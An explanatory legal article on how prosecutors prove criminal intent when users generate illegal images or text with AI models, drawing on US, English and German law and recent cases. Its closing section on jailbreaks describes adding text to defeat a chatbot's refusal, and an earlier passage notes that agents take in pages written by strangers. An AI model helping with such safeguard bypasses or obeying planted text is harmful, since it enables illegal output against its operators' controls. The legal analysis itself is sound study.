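# Criminal intent when a user and an AI model jointly produce illegal output

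## What must a prosecutor prove about a person's mind, and why does a generative model make it harder?

A prosecutor must usually prove both what a defendant did and what the defendant meant, knew or risked while doing it. Generative AI models, which turn instructions into text, images, video or computer code, complicate both questions because the output depends only partly on the person who typed the request. It also depends on chance and on how companies built and configured the system. Courts developed the rules about defendants' mental states long before such models existed, in cases about burning houses and a concrete block that fell on a taxi, and prosecutors now have to apply those rules to chat logs.

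### The act and the mind

The outward part of an offence, called the *actus reus*, consists of conduct, circumstances and a result. In a case of criminal damage, the conduct might be lighting a fire, the circumstance that the property belongs to someone else, and the result that it burns. The *mens rea* is the mental state that the prosecution must prove. *Artificial Guilt?*, Just Security's guide for practising lawyers to criminal liability for generative AI, explains that most offences need both parts. Thinking about harming someone is therefore not a crime by itself, and causing harm by accident usually isn't either.

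Act and mind must also coincide in time. The Judiciary of England and Wales' *Crown Court Compendium Part I* (2024), the handbook that judges use when they instruct juries, contains a standard direction that the defendant must have had the intention at the time of the alleged offence. Nobody has to prove planning, and later regret changes nothing. (People who drink to get up the courage for a crime are an exception. For them the moment that counts is when they start drinking.)

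Under this timing rule, someone who receives an illegal generated image without having wanted it does not become guilty of making it by deciding a minute later to keep it. Keeping it may be a separate offence. Under the *Model Penal Code*, possession counts as an act once a person has been aware of controlling a thing for long enough to get rid of it.

Mens rea is different from motive, and it generally does not include knowing the law. A user who knows what an image shows but believes it is legal normally has no defence.

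### Four levels of fault

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, drafted the *Model Penal Code* as a template for legislatures. The Code has no legal force of its own, but many US states based their criminal codes on it. Section 2.02 defines four levels of fault, listed here from most to least serious.

- *Purpose:* the person's "conscious object" is to behave in that way or to cause that result.
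- *Knowledge:* the person is aware that the relevant circumstances exist, or is aware that the result is "practically certain" to follow.
- *Recklessness:* the person "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk", and doing so departs grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave.
- *Negligence:* the person should be aware of such a risk but is not, and the failure to notice departs grossly from reasonable care.

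Drivers can hit a pedestrian with the same car, on the same street, and cause the same injury, but with different states of mind. A driver acts with purpose if he steers at a neighbour he hates, wanting to hit him. He acts knowingly if he is fleeing a robbery, sees someone in his path and drives on, even though he would much prefer a clear road. Justice Elena Kagan used both examples in a 2021 opinion for the US Supreme Court, Courthouse News reported. A driver is reckless if he runs a red light because he is late for work, aware that somebody may be crossing. He is negligent at most if he is fiddling with the radio and never notices the light.

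The difference can add years to a prison sentence. Kagan's drivers come from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Borden v. United States* (2021), a case about a federal law that sets a fifteen-year minimum sentence for people who illegally possess a gun after three convictions for a "violent felony". The Court held that an offence requiring only recklessness cannot count as a violent felony. Kagan relied on the section 2.02 definitions, according to the American Law Institute's *US Supreme Court Cites Model Penal Code* (2021).

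Under section 2.02, the prosecution must also prove at least recklessness where a statute names no mental state. It must prove fault separately for each material element of an offence, and a person's mental state can differ from one element to the next. A user may have the purpose of generating an image, know that it will be sexual, and be careless about whether the figure in it will look like a child. Whether that user is guilty depends on the mental state the offence requires for that last element.

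### Where England and Germany draw the lines

English law has no single criminal code, and judges have defined terms such as intention case by case. A person who acts in order to bring about a result intends it, however small the chance of success. So a user who sends a hundred prompts hoping that one will get past a filter intends the illegal output from the first attempt.

In English law, a jury may find that a defendant intended a result he did not aim at only if the result was virtually certain and he realised that it was. The leading case is *Regina v. Woollin* (1998), decided by the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court. A father lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son against something hard, fracturing the child's skull and killing him. Prosecutors did not argue that he wanted to cause serious injury. The trial judge told the jury that it could find intention if the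 man must have realised there was a "substantial risk" of such injury, and the jury convicted him of murder. The Lords substituted manslaughter because the judge's phrase had blurred the line between intention and recklessness. The Judiciary of England and Wales warns judges against replacing "virtually certain" with even "very high probability".

Lord Steyn, who gave the main speech, accepted that a terrorist whose bomb kills a disposal officer might escape a murder conviction under the test, because the terrorist may not have foreseen that death as virtually certain. Steyn answered that manslaughter remains available and can carry a life sentence. That answer works only where there is a lesser offence, and not every offence that generated content might involve has one.

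The English test for recklessness comes from *R v G* (2003). The Law Gazette's digest of rulings, *Disclosure of information by prosecution*, reports that two boys aged 11 and 12 set fire to newspapers in the yard behind a shop. The fire spread and did about £1 million of damage. Neither boy had recognised the danger. The Lords held that a person is reckless about a result only if they are aware of a risk that it will occur and taking that risk is unreasonable in the circumstances they know about. Someone who notices the risk and then pushes it out of mind still counts as aware.

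The English test for recklessness sets no minimum size of risk, and judges need not qualify the word "risk". The American definition requires a "substantial" risk. Suppose a user knows that a model produces something illegal once in ten thousand runs. An American defendant could argue that the risk was too small to count. In England the question would be whether running the model was reasonable, and a user with a legitimate purpose could fairly argue that it was.

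German law instead draws the main line between conditional intent and negligence. Someone who sees a result as possible and accepts it has conditional intent (*dolus eventualis*), which German courts treat as a true form of intent, sufficient for most intentional crimes. Someone who sees the same danger but seriously trusts that it will not materialise is only negligent. Two users could therefore type the same prompt with the same estimate of the risk, and only the one who accepted the outcome could be convicted of an intentional offence. In international criminal law, too, responsibility may sometimes depend on whether a person knowingly accepted the risk of a criminal consequence, according to Coco's *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law* (2026). Conditional intent is different from "conditional purpose" in the *Model Penal Code*, which describes someone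 who means to do a thing if some condition is met.

### Closed eyes, and offences that need no guilty mind

US courts treat wilful blindness, or deliberately avoiding learning a fact, as knowledge. The U.S. Supreme Court borrowed this doctrine from criminal law in *Global-Tech Appliances*, a 2011 patent case. Under that decision, the defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. The Court placed this state of mind above both recklessness and negligence. It reasoned, in a passage quoted by the law firm Day Pitney, that people who know enough to blind themselves to the proof in effect already know the fact. Justice Kennedy alone dissented on whether wilful blindness should be enough where a law requires actual knowledge.

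The *Model Penal Code* requires prosecutors to prove less. Awareness of a high probability that a fact exists is enough, even without deliberate avoidance, unless the person actually believes that the fact does not exist. English judges treat deliberately not asking as evidence from which a jury may find knowledge. They draw what Mr Justice Devlin called a "vast distinction" between that and merely failing to make the inquiries that a prudent person would make.

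Wilful blindness concerns facts that already exist, so it fits generated content better after the model has produced it than before. A user who strongly suspects that a folder of generated images contains illegal ones, and refuses to open it for that reason, is a textbook case. When a user types a prompt, however, the output is still a future result, and section 2.02 requires the user to be aware that such a result is practically certain.

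For a limited class of strict liability offences, the defendant's state of mind does not matter, and even a reasonable mistake is no defence. The Congressional Research Service's *Mental States in Criminal Law* gives explosives and toxic substances as typical subjects, because people can expect such dangerous things to be regulated. Strict liability would remove most of the difficulties that generative models raise, but it would also convict people who did not expect what the model produced. Foster (2021), in *Mens Rea*, describes bills in the US Congress that would instead have read a requirement of knowledge or wilfulness into many federal offences whose text is unclear. Supporters argued that strict liability gives people no fair warning.

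### Principals and helpers

The person who commits the offence is the principal. Others may also be guilty if they assist or encourage the crime or join a conspiracy, but US law generally requires proof of a more demanding mental state for them. According to Just Security, a principal must usually have acted knowingly. For an aider, knowing that a crime is under way is not enough, and the prosecutor must prove that the aider took some affirmative step with the purpose of seeing the crime succeed.

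The distinction matters because several parties contribute to a generated output in different roles. The *user* writes the prompt. The *operator* runs the product and sets its standing instructions, and the *developer* makes the model; one company may be both. Users are the most likely principals. Companies are more often possible helpers, and the purpose requirement protects those that offer a general tool that someone else abuses.

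### How an output comes about

A developer trains a generative model by running enormous quantities of text or images through a network and adjusting its numerical weights, potentially trillions of them, until the network reproduces the patterns in the data. Further training teaches the model to follow some instructions and refuse others. As a result, the finished model will produce certain kinds of output at certain rates, even when nobody has asked for them.

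The operator then adds a system prompt, instructions that the model receives with every conversation and the user normally cannot see. Many products also insert notes from earlier chats or documents found by a search, and some image services rewrite the user's request before the image model receives it. The user's words may be a small part of what the model processes.

Even with all of this fixed, the output can vary. A language model writes in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step the network assigns a score $z_i$ to each candidate token, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

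$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

It then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. $T$ is a setting called temperature. If there are only two possible tokens and their scores differ by 2, the model draws the lower-scoring one about 12% of the time at a temperature of 1, about 2% at 0.5 and about 27% at 2. A page of text takes several hundred draws, and each one changes the probabilities for all that follow, so an unlikely word near the start can change the rest of the answer. Many image models start from random noise instead, and different noise produces a different picture from the same prompt.

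An agent is a model that acts through tools, for instance by running code or sending messages, to reach a goal someone has given it. The model outputs a command, software carries it out and feeds the result back as new input, and the cycle repeats, perhaps hundreds of times. A web page the agent opens at step forty becomes part of the input at step forty-one, even though the user has never read the page and a stranger may have written it.

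How much of the process a user can see and control depends on the product. A person using a commercial chatbot sees a prompt and an answer. A person running a downloadable model on a home computer may have written the system prompt, set the temperature, fixed the random starting point and added components that specialise the model in a certain kind of image. Steering is anything a person does to make a particular kind of output more likely, including trying again and again. The same typed sentence is therefore evidence of quite different states of mind in these two settings.

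### What chance does to proof

Just Security describes two kinds of unpredictability. A model may respond differently to the same input, so an output cannot always be reproduced. Models may also show abilities or behaviour that neither their makers nor their users expected. Neither kind helps a defendant who plainly wanted the result, but both make it harder to prove knowledge, the mental state one level below purpose.

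If a harmless-looking prompt yields an illegal image in 1% of runs, a user who sends it once cannot be practically certain of getting one. Over a hundred runs, the chance of at least one illegal image is $1-0.99^{100}$, or about 63%, and over a thousand it exceeds 99.99%. A user who knows the rate and leaves the program running overnight is therefore practically certain of producing illegal material. Section 2.02 attaches knowledge to the defendant's "conduct", so whether the user acted knowingly can depend on whether a court treats that conduct as one prompt or the whole night's session.

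The calculation also assumes that the user knows the rate, which ordinary users rarely do. Developers can measure it and so tend to have the best information about the risk, yet their guilt tends to be the hardest to prove. A company that serves millions of people may be practically certain that someone will receive illegal output, but it does not know who, and such general knowledge falls short of the purpose that aiding requires.

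Coco describes the wider difficulty as a "problem of many hands", because programmers, companies and users all contribute to the result, and a "problem of many things", because vast and varied training data also influence it in ways that no individual controls or knows about. Coco writes about war crimes and persecution, for which the statutes of international courts have generally set a high mental standard, but the same difficulty arises with any offence that requires intent or knowledge.

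### Which human had the guilty mind

Present law does not allow an AI system to be held criminally responsible. The *Model Penal Code* defines a "person" as a natural person or, where relevant, a corporation or an unincorporated association. By Coco's account, the dominant position in international law is also that an AI system cannot bear criminal responsibility, because it lacks the awareness that every form of mens rea requires and punishment would mean nothing to it. A minority of scholars argue that sufficiently autonomous systems should one day be held responsible. For now, a court has to find a human being, or a company acting through human beings, who had the required state of mind. Sometimes it will find nobody. The legal scholars Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch call such an event a "hard AI crime", meaning one that cannot be traced to any person's wrongful act.

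How hard it is to find a guilty mind depends on what the human was trying to do. In *Generative AI and criminal law*, Panattoni (2025) treats the harm as the product of an interaction between people and system. Interactions are either malicious, meaning somebody designs or uses them to commit a crime, or dangerous, meaning they begin lawfully and go wrong. In Panattoni's view, malicious interactions raise few problems of attribution because a human with criminal intent stands behind them. That holds once intent is established, but a prosecutor starts with a prompt and an output and must infer from them which kind of interaction took place. Most cases follow one of four patterns.

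1. In a *direct request*, the user asks in plain words for something illegal and gets it, as in the allegations against Steven Anderegg, whom US prosecutors charged over AI-generated images. The words are strong evidence of purpose, so any doubt is likely to concern whether the user knew the facts that make the output illegal.
2. In a *jailbreak*, the user crafts input to make the model produce what its safeguards should refuse. Here the doubt is whether the user wanted the illegal output itself or only wanted to find out whether the safeguard would fail.
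3. In *unrequested escalation*, the output is more extreme than the request, or of a different legal kind; Panattoni cites research in which language models slid into offensive language after seemingly innocuous prompts. The doubt is whether the user foresaw the excess at all and, if so, whether as a near certainty or as a risk worth running.
4. In *agent action*, someone sets a goal, often a lawful one, and the system breaks the law on the way to it. The doubt is whether anyone was aware of the risk of that particular step when they set the goal, granted the tools or approved the plan.

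## Does a person who types a prompt commit the criminal act?

A direct request leaves little doubt about what the user wanted, so a defence lawyer may dispute the act instead, arguing that the user only typed a sentence and software made the picture. Courts have good reasons to reject that argument when the picture matches the request, and one American jury has convicted a man of producing images that a website generated for him. Cases in which the model refuses the prompt are harder.

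### United States v. Anderegg

In October 2023, Meta reported that an Instagram user had sent what looked like AI-generated child sexual abuse material (CSAM) to a minor's account. Investigators traced the user's account to Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin software engineer with a background in AI models. Prosecutors alleged, in the Justice Department's *Man Arrested for Producing, Distributing, and Possessing AI-Generated Images of Minors*, that he had told a 15-year-old boy how he turned text prompts into images of minors with Stable Diffusion, an image model that anyone can download and run at home.

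The appeal court's opinion in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (Lee, 2026) gives the government's fuller account. Anderegg allegedly installed the model on his own laptop and added software components that enabled it to depict human genitalia. He then allegedly wrote curated prompts and refined the results with negative prompts, which specify what to leave out, to exclude adults. The court said this process generated hundreds of images, while prosecutors had earlier said thousands.

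A negative prompt gives the user a second control over the picture. Stable Diffusion turns its starting noise into a picture over several dozen steps. At each step the network estimates the remaining noise twice, once under the user's prompt $p$ and once under the negative prompt $n$, and the software combines the two estimates:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon(x,n) + s\,\big[\epsilon(x,p) - \epsilon(x,n)\big]$$

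Here $x$ is the half-finished image and $s$ is a number the user can set. When $s$ is greater than 1, every step pushes the image towards $p$ and away from $n$. Someone who wants an empty beach can put "people" in the negative prompt and raise $s$ if swimmers keep appearing.

Prosecutors charged Anderegg with knowingly producing, distributing and possessing the images, and with knowingly transferring them to a minor under sixteen. The main statute, 18 U.S.C. § 1466A, covers obscene images of minors and does not require that the minor exist. On the production count, prosecutors would have to prove that he knew he was making images and knew what they showed, but not that he knew a court would find them obscene. The negative prompts, if proved, are strong evidence of that knowledge, because someone who uses them to exclude adults from a picture has probably thought about the age of the people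 in it.

Anderegg moved to dismiss the charges before trial. The trial judge dismissed the possession count and kept the other three. On 25 August 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit, which covers Wisconsin, Illinois and Indiana, upheld the dismissal of the possession count.

The full opinion, which the legal site LAW.co reprints in *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), follows a line of Supreme Court cases. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Court held that a state cannot punish someone merely for possessing obscene material in private. It allowed an exception for images of real children in *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), because a state may try to destroy the market that exploits them. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), it declined to extend that reasoning to images made without a real child.

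The government conceded that the images Anderegg was charged with possessing depicted no actual child and that it would rely only on possession at home for this count. It argued that such images help abusers groom children, that they may make abuse seem normal, that banning them would shrink the market for real CSAM, and that realistic fakes make real victims harder to identify. The appeal judges replied that the Supreme Court had rejected all four arguments in 2002. They had misgivings about applying that decision to current technology, but held that only the Supreme Court could change it.

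The ruling protects only the possession at home of wholly virtual obscene images, and only on the facts alleged against Anderegg. The judges did not strike down the statute or review the production, distribution and transfer counts, which still stand. Anderegg had claimed a right to produce such images at home as well as to keep them, according to Rissman (2025), in *Judge rules possession of AI-generated child porn could be protected*, but the trial judge let the production count go ahead.

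Lee and one of the two other judges added a separate opinion asking the Supreme Court for guidance. They pointed to research that found hundreds of CSAM images in a major training dataset. Demand for generated images might therefore increase demand for real ones to train on, which would make the reasoning in *Osborne* apply again. The legal scholar Clay Calvert (2026) also argues in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must* that the Supreme Court should clarify the law.

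For now, prosecutors in those three states cannot safely rely on a possession charge when someone generates wholly virtual images at home and shows them to nobody. Such a case therefore depends largely on whether typing a prompt counts as producing the images.

### What two juries decided

A federal jury in Ohio convicted Cody Prater in early 2026 without having to decide whether typing a prompt is the criminal act. The Justice Department's *Repeat Sex Offender Convicted of Child Exploitation Offenses* describes evidence that he used a text-to-image program to turn his own prompts into photorealistic depictions of child sexual abuse. But his four convictions were for receiving and possessing material, some of it generated and some of it showing real children, and not for producing it.

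The prompts still mattered because they tied the content of the images to words Prater had chosen. It is much harder for a man to say he didn't know what an illegal file contained if he typed a description of it than if he just found it on his computer. Section 1466A covers both producing and receiving, with the same penalties, so prosecutors can often choose whichever is easier to prove. "Receiving" fits an image that arrives from a company's server reasonably well, but it fits less well when a program on the defendant's own laptop made the image, since nobody sent it to him.

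Prater also challenged his indictment under the First Amendment. The trial judge ruled that the Constitution does not protect receiving or possessing obscene generated material of this kind. For possession at home, this is hard to reconcile with the later ruling in Anderegg's case, but that ruling does not bind courts in Ohio, which is outside the Seventh Circuit.

A jury convicted Jeremy Koppenhaver on a production count. In June 2024, a customer in a coffee shop in Springfield, Missouri, told the police that Koppenhaver was using the shop's internet connection to try to generate child pornography. Officers seized his laptop. Data from the images showed that he had been using an AI image website to depict female celebrities as minors suffering sexual abuse, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Western District of Missouri's *Jury Convicts Springfield Man of Receiving Child Pornography*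 (2026). The data was therefore evidence of both the act and his purpose, because it linked the images to his use of the site and showed what he was trying to depict.

On 2 June 2026, after about 50 minutes, the jury found Koppenhaver guilty of producing obscene images and of receiving child pornography. It convicted him of production even though he, unlike Anderegg, had used somebody else's website. The verdict only modestly supports a general rule, because juries don't give reasons and their verdicts don't bind other courts. This jury had also seen images of real children from his laptop and evidence that he had searched the web for more.

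### Tools, innocent agents and broken chains

Courts have never needed a special doctrine for ordinary tools. Someone who forges a banknote on a photocopier has made the forgery, although he drew none of the lines and may not know how the machine works. Comparing a generative model to a human helper instead does not help a defendant much, even though the model determines much more of the output than a photocopier does and often produces sentences in reply.

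English law treats a person who commits a crime through an innocent agent as the principal. An innocent agent is someone who performs the act but is not criminally responsible for it, such as a child below the age of criminal responsibility. Courts disregard the agent's participation, as vLex's *Secondary Liability In The Criminal Law* explains.

In *Regina v Cogan and Another* (1975), usually called *Cogan and Leak*, Leak persuaded Cogan to have sex with Leak's wife, who did not consent. Cogan believed that she did, and the Court of Appeal held that because of this belief he was not guilty of rape. But it upheld Leak's conviction, reasoning that Leak had the guilty mind and had persuaded Cogan "to use his body as the instrument for the necessary physical act".

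The case is imperfect authority for calling a prompter the principal, because the court upheld a conviction for aiding and abetting, and its reasoning has critics. Under Australia's federal Criminal Code, the agent's conduct must be something that would have been an offence if the defendant had done it himself. The Code implicitly rejects the decision, according to the Australian Attorney-General's Department's *Innocent agency*, because a husband at that time could not have been convicted of raping his wife in person. A user who asks a model for an illegal image would usually meet the Code's requirement, since drawing the same image by hand would usually be an offence too.

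The Law Commission's *Participating in Crime* (2007), a review of the English law on helpers, lists innocent agency among that law's specific problems. One difficulty is that some crimes, such as rape, seem by definition to require an act of the defendant's own body. The verbs "produce" and "create" do not require this, because people routinely produce things using machines and employees.

Strictly speaking, a model cannot be an innocent agent, because the doctrine concerns people. The *Model Penal Code*, for instance, refers to an "innocent or irresponsible person". This limit does not help the user, because a court that treats a child's theft as the act of the adult who sent the child has even less reason to treat software as a separate participant.

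The defendant could argue instead that the model broke the chain of causation between prompt and image. In the leading English case, *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), a man supplied heroin to another man, who injected it and died. The House of Lords held that the supplier had not caused the drug to be administered, because a later act by another person breaks the chain if it is free, deliberate and informed. The man who injected the heroin was a responsible adult who knew what he was injecting, so his act met that test.

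The Court of Appeal applied the rule in *Benjamin Field and The King* in April 2026. Field had provided whisky to Peter Farquhar, secretly intending him to die, and Farquhar died after taking whisky and a sedative. The judges held that Field's hidden intention did not make Farquhar's decision to drink any less free, deliberate or informed. They quashed the murder conviction, ordered a retrial and gave the prosecution permission to appeal to the UK Supreme Court, so the law may change.

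A model's output does not meet the *Kennedy* test, because no person chooses to produce it. The user who typed the prompt can therefore be the principal. If he emails the same request to a human illustrator who knowingly draws the illegal picture, the illustrator makes that choice and is the principal, and the user is guilty, if at all, as an accessory who encouraged the crime. Under the reasoning in *Field*, this could be so as long as the illustrator understood what he was drawing, even if he knew nothing of the user's private purposes.

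The developer's choices do not break the chain of causation between the prompt and the output, because they came before the prompt. Chance usually does not break it either. Someone who sets fire to a shed is still responsible for burning it down, even if nobody could have predicted which wall would catch first. Section 2.03 of the *Model Penal Code* requires that the result would not have happened without the defendant's conduct and is not too remote or accidental. An image that matches the user's request is not too remote or accidental, but an output that goes far beyond the request is much harder to attribute to the user.

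The rule in *Kennedy* rests on the idea that adults answer for their own choices, which a model cannot do under present law. A model, unlike a fire, can refuse, and refusing looks like choosing. But a spam filter also blocks messages, and nobody thinks it is responsible for the ones it lets through. If a legislature made AI systems legal persons, courts would have to reconsider this argument.

### If a prompt doesn't make you an author, can it make you a criminal?

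The U.S. Copyright Office's view of prompting seems to point the other way. Its *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025) announced the conclusion that copyright protects an AI output only where a human author has determined enough of its expressive elements. IPWatchdog's *Part Two* (2025) quotes the Office's finding that, with current technology, "prompts alone do not provide sufficient human control" to make the user an author.

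According to HHR Art Law's *Copyright Office Issues Second Report on Generative AI* (2025), the Copyright Office reasoned that prompts are instructions that convey ideas, which copyright does not protect, and that users do not control how the system processes them. The Office compared the user to a client who may have a general vision but hires an artist to make the work, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *With Enough Human Contribution, AI-Generated Outputs May Be Copyright Protectable* (2025). A user who enters his own original drawing can have copyright in whatever part of it remains visible in the output.

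A Colorado court has been considering the same issue in *Allen v. Perlmutter*. Mr Allen generated many images with Midjourney, a commercial image service, chose his favourite and revised it in Photoshop. FKKS's *Copyrighting AI and Art* reports that he complains of a double standard, because photographers get copyright even when chance affects the picture. Government lawyers answered that he had communicated ideas to a system that then made its own expressive choices. The U.S. Copyright Office's *US Reply Brief and Cross Motion for Summary Judgment* (January 2026) describes the Midjourney picture as a "machine-made image". The court had not ruled as of mid-2026.

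The same government says that Allen did not make his picture and that Anderegg produced his. Both positions can be right, because copyright officials look for the person who chose the particular expression, such as the composition or the line of a face, while a prosecutor has to prove that the defendant caused an image of a prohibited kind to exist, with the required state of mind. A user who asks for an illegal image and could receive any of a million does not choose which one he gets, but he is responsible for getting one of them.

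The hired-artist comparison also works differently in a criminal court, because the artist would be the principal offender and software cannot be. If nobody is the author under copyright law, the picture has no protection, which does no great harm. But if a criminal court found that nobody produced an illegal image, a person could obtain one on purpose without committing the offence of making it.

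The Copyright Office's findings could still help some defendants. If a prompt did not mention age and the figure in the picture looks fifteen, the defendant could cite the government's own view that users do not control how a model processes their words. That would support his claim that he neither chose the detail nor knew it was coming. The findings would help a defendant like Anderegg much less, because they concern prompts alone and he is accused of also modifying the software and refining its output.

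Peter Henderson, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Mark Lemley gave an early statement of the wider problem in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023). They were mostly concerned with whether companies could be liable for what their models write. Section 230, a US law from 1996, makes online services immune from many claims over content that someone else provided, so a court has to decide who created the content. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley argued that the answer depends on technical details, such as whether the system quoted another person's words from a web page or invented an accusation.

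Section 230 does not restrict federal criminal prosecutions, so it would not have affected the cases above, but its definition of a content provider is still useful. The definition covers anyone responsible for creating or developing content "in whole or in part", so several parties can have created the same output. Finding that a user produced an image therefore does not settle whether a company also helped create it.

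### Creating and requesting under English law

A legislature can punish the request itself, which avoids arguments about what the model contributed. Section 138 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* added two offences to the Sexual Offences Act 2003, one for creating fake intimate images of adults and one for requesting them. Both came into force on 6 February 2026.

Under section 66E, the prosecution must prove that:

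- the defendant intentionally created a "purported intimate image" of another person, which means one that appears to be a photograph or film of an adult in an intimate state but is not, or is not only, a real one;
- the person shown did not consent to its creation; and
- the defendant did not reasonably believe that they consented.

The user must intend to create an image of that particular person. A user who asks for a picture of an imaginary woman and gets one who happens to look like his neighbour has not intentionally created an image of the neighbour. An honest belief that the person consented is no defence if the belief was unreasonable. In judging whether it was reasonable, the court must consider all the circumstances, including any steps the user took to find out whether the person agreed. Retouching a real intimate photograph is not an offence under this section as long as the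 result shows nothing more intimate than the original and nobody who was not already in it.

Section 66F makes it an offence to intentionally request the creation of a purported intimate image of an adult, "in general or specific terms", without that person's consent to the request itself. The prosecution must prove the lack of consent. The prompt "Make her naked" would qualify, as would a paragraph of instructions. It is also an offence to request that such an image, if created, include or exclude something, which is close to what a negative prompt does. The offence is complete even if nobody makes the image.

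Under both sections, a reasonable excuse is a defence, but the defendant must prove it. The Act gives no examples of one. Ministers must review how the defence is working and publish the results within two years. Only magistrates' courts can try the offences, and the maximum prison term is currently six months.

Section 66F seems to suit generative AI except in how it defines a request. A request must either be "directed to a particular person or persons" or be made available to one or more persons. A model running on the user's own computer is not a person, and nobody else can see the prompt, so typing it is not a request under section 66F.

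If the model produces the image, the user has created it under section 66E. The Act does not define "creating", and a defendant could argue that Parliament deliberately separated people who create images from people who ask for them. But under that reading, someone who makes such images with software at home would commit neither the creating offence nor the requesting offence, and Parliament is very unlikely to have wanted that. English courts have also read similar words broadly. In *R v Harrison* (2007), the Court of Appeal accepted that a man browsing the web could "make" indecent photographs that pop-up windows saved automatically.

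It is less clear whether a prompt to an online service is a request. In English statutes "person" normally includes a company, so a user who types into a company's website has arguably directed a request to that company. The argument is strongest for a site that offers to undress people in photographs for a fee, because complying with the conditions of an offer counts as a request under section 66F. It is weaker for a general chatbot whose owner has made no such offer and whose staff will probably never read the prompt. Courts tend to resolve real doubt about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, so the safer reading is that an ordinary prompt to a chatbot is not a request.

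The table assumes that the user acted intentionally, without consent and without a reasonable excuse.

| What happens | Creating (66E) | Requesting (66F) |
|---|---|---|
| A model on the user's own computer makes the image | Yes | No |
| A model on the user's own computer refuses | No | No |
| A company's online service makes the image | Yes | Arguable |
| A company's online service refuses | No | Arguable |
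| Another person makes the image for the user | Possibly, as an accessory | Yes |
| Another person refuses | No | Yes |

### When the model refuses

Submitting a prompt that the model refuses can be a criminal attempt, depending on the offence. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a person attempts a crime that requires a result if he does anything with the purpose of causing that result, or believing that it will follow without his doing anything more. A user who submits a plain request for an illegal image has done everything he thinks necessary. If the model refuses, he is like a shooter whose gun jams. Section 1466A, the statute in Anderegg's case, expressly covers attempts.

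Stopping after the refusal would not normally help him. The Code allows a defence to people who voluntarily abandon a crime and prevent it, but giving up because the crime is harder than expected does not count as voluntary.

In England, the general offence of attempt under the Criminal Attempts Act 1981 covers only crimes that a jury can try, which excludes the offence in section 66E. A user whose home model refuses to make a fake nude of a colleague has therefore probably committed neither of the new offences nor an attempt. If he asks for an indecent image of a child, he can be charged with attempt, because a jury can try the crime of making one. The prosecution would have to prove that he intended to make the image and that his act was "more than merely preparatory". A complete prompt should satisfy the second requirement, and it is no defence that the filter would always have blocked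 it.

Intention may be hard to prove if the prompt was vague, and recklessness about what the model might produce is not enough for an attempt. A model's refusal is weak evidence of intention because safeguards also block harmless requests from novelists and doctors, so a prosecutor would need to rely on the user's words.

American courts have accepted that messages alone can sometimes amount to an attempt. Casemine's *Attempted Child Exploitation via Intermediaries under 18 U.S.C. § 2251(a)* discusses *United States v. Carpenter*, a Seventh Circuit decision from December 2025 about a defendant who communicated only with an adult intermediary. A prompt to a model is closer to the final act than messages like these, because the user needs only the software to work, while the defendant still needs another person to act.

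### Soliciting or conspiring with a machine

Solicitation means asking someone else to commit a crime, and it is complete when the defendant asks. Under the *Model Penal Code*, the defendant must ask "another person" to do something that would be a crime. Prompting a model does not meet this requirement, because a model is not a person and cannot commit a crime. The English offences of encouraging or assisting crime have the same limitation. According to vLex, nobody has to go on to commit the encouraged crime, but there must be an offence that the encouragement could lead someone to commit.

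Conspiracy fits even worse, because it requires an agreement. A chatbot may reply "Sure, let's do it" to a user who proposes a burglary, but English law requires an agreement with another person, and US federal law requires at least two people who really agree. The *Model Penal Code* defines conspiracy more broadly, so a defendant can be guilty even if the other party was an undercover officer who only pretended to agree. But the officer is still a person, and the Code does not extend the rule to software.

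There is a case for extending conspiracy law to people who plan crimes with an AI model. Conspiracy laws exist partly because people who plan together are more capable, and less likely to back out, than people who plan alone. A model that is available at any hour and rarely stops helping might have a similar effect. But punishing the conversation alone would catch people who were fantasising, writing fiction or testing the system, and who had not involved anybody else in a crime.

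Whether a prompt counts as solicitation matters less when the model can act. If a user tells an agent with access to a bank's systems to transfer a stranger's savings, and intends it to obey, he has tried to steal the money with a tool. He is guilty of attempted theft if the transfer fails, and prosecutors don't need to show that he solicited anyone.

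## What does a jailbreak prove about the user's intent?

A jailbreak usually proves that the user expected the model to refuse. It does not by itself prove that the user wanted something illegal, because people also get past safeguards out of curiosity, out of annoyance, or as part of a job testing them. A prosecutor can still offer a jailbreak as circumstantial evidence, and a jury may infer from it what the user was thinking.

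### Three inferences

A prosecutor might ask the jury to infer any of three things:

- the user knew that the system would refuse a plain request;
- the user knew that the content was illegal;
- the user wanted this particular output.

The easiest thing to prove is usually that the user knew the system would refuse. Kilovaty (2024), in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime*, describes researchers who asked a chatbot for a social media post encouraging drunk driving. The chatbot refused until they added text whose only purpose was to defeat the safeguard. Nobody adds such text by accident, but other jailbreaks look much more like ordinary requests, and Kilovaty accepts that an ordinary user may sometimes manipulate a model without meaning to.

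A jailbreak does not prove that the user knew the content was illegal, because companies write their rules to avoid lawsuits and bad publicity as well as to obey the law. A chatbot may refuse to write a sex scene between adults or to imitate a living politician, and a user who gets around those refusals has often broken the company's terms without breaking the law.

Prosecutors rarely need to prove that the user knew the law, though. They more often need to prove that he knew the relevant facts, and the wording of a refusal can help them. A user learns almost nothing from "I can't help with that." But if the message explains that the service won't make nude pictures of real people without their consent, a user who reads it and carries on without asking anyone will struggle to persuade an English court that he reasonably believed the woman in the picture had agreed.

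A jailbreak prompt often combines text that defeats the safeguard with text that specifies what the model should produce. The specification is the main evidence that the user's purpose was to get that output, just as it would be in a direct request. The effort of getting past the safeguard also suggests that the user was serious. If the specification is vague, the user may only have wanted to see whether the safeguard would fail.

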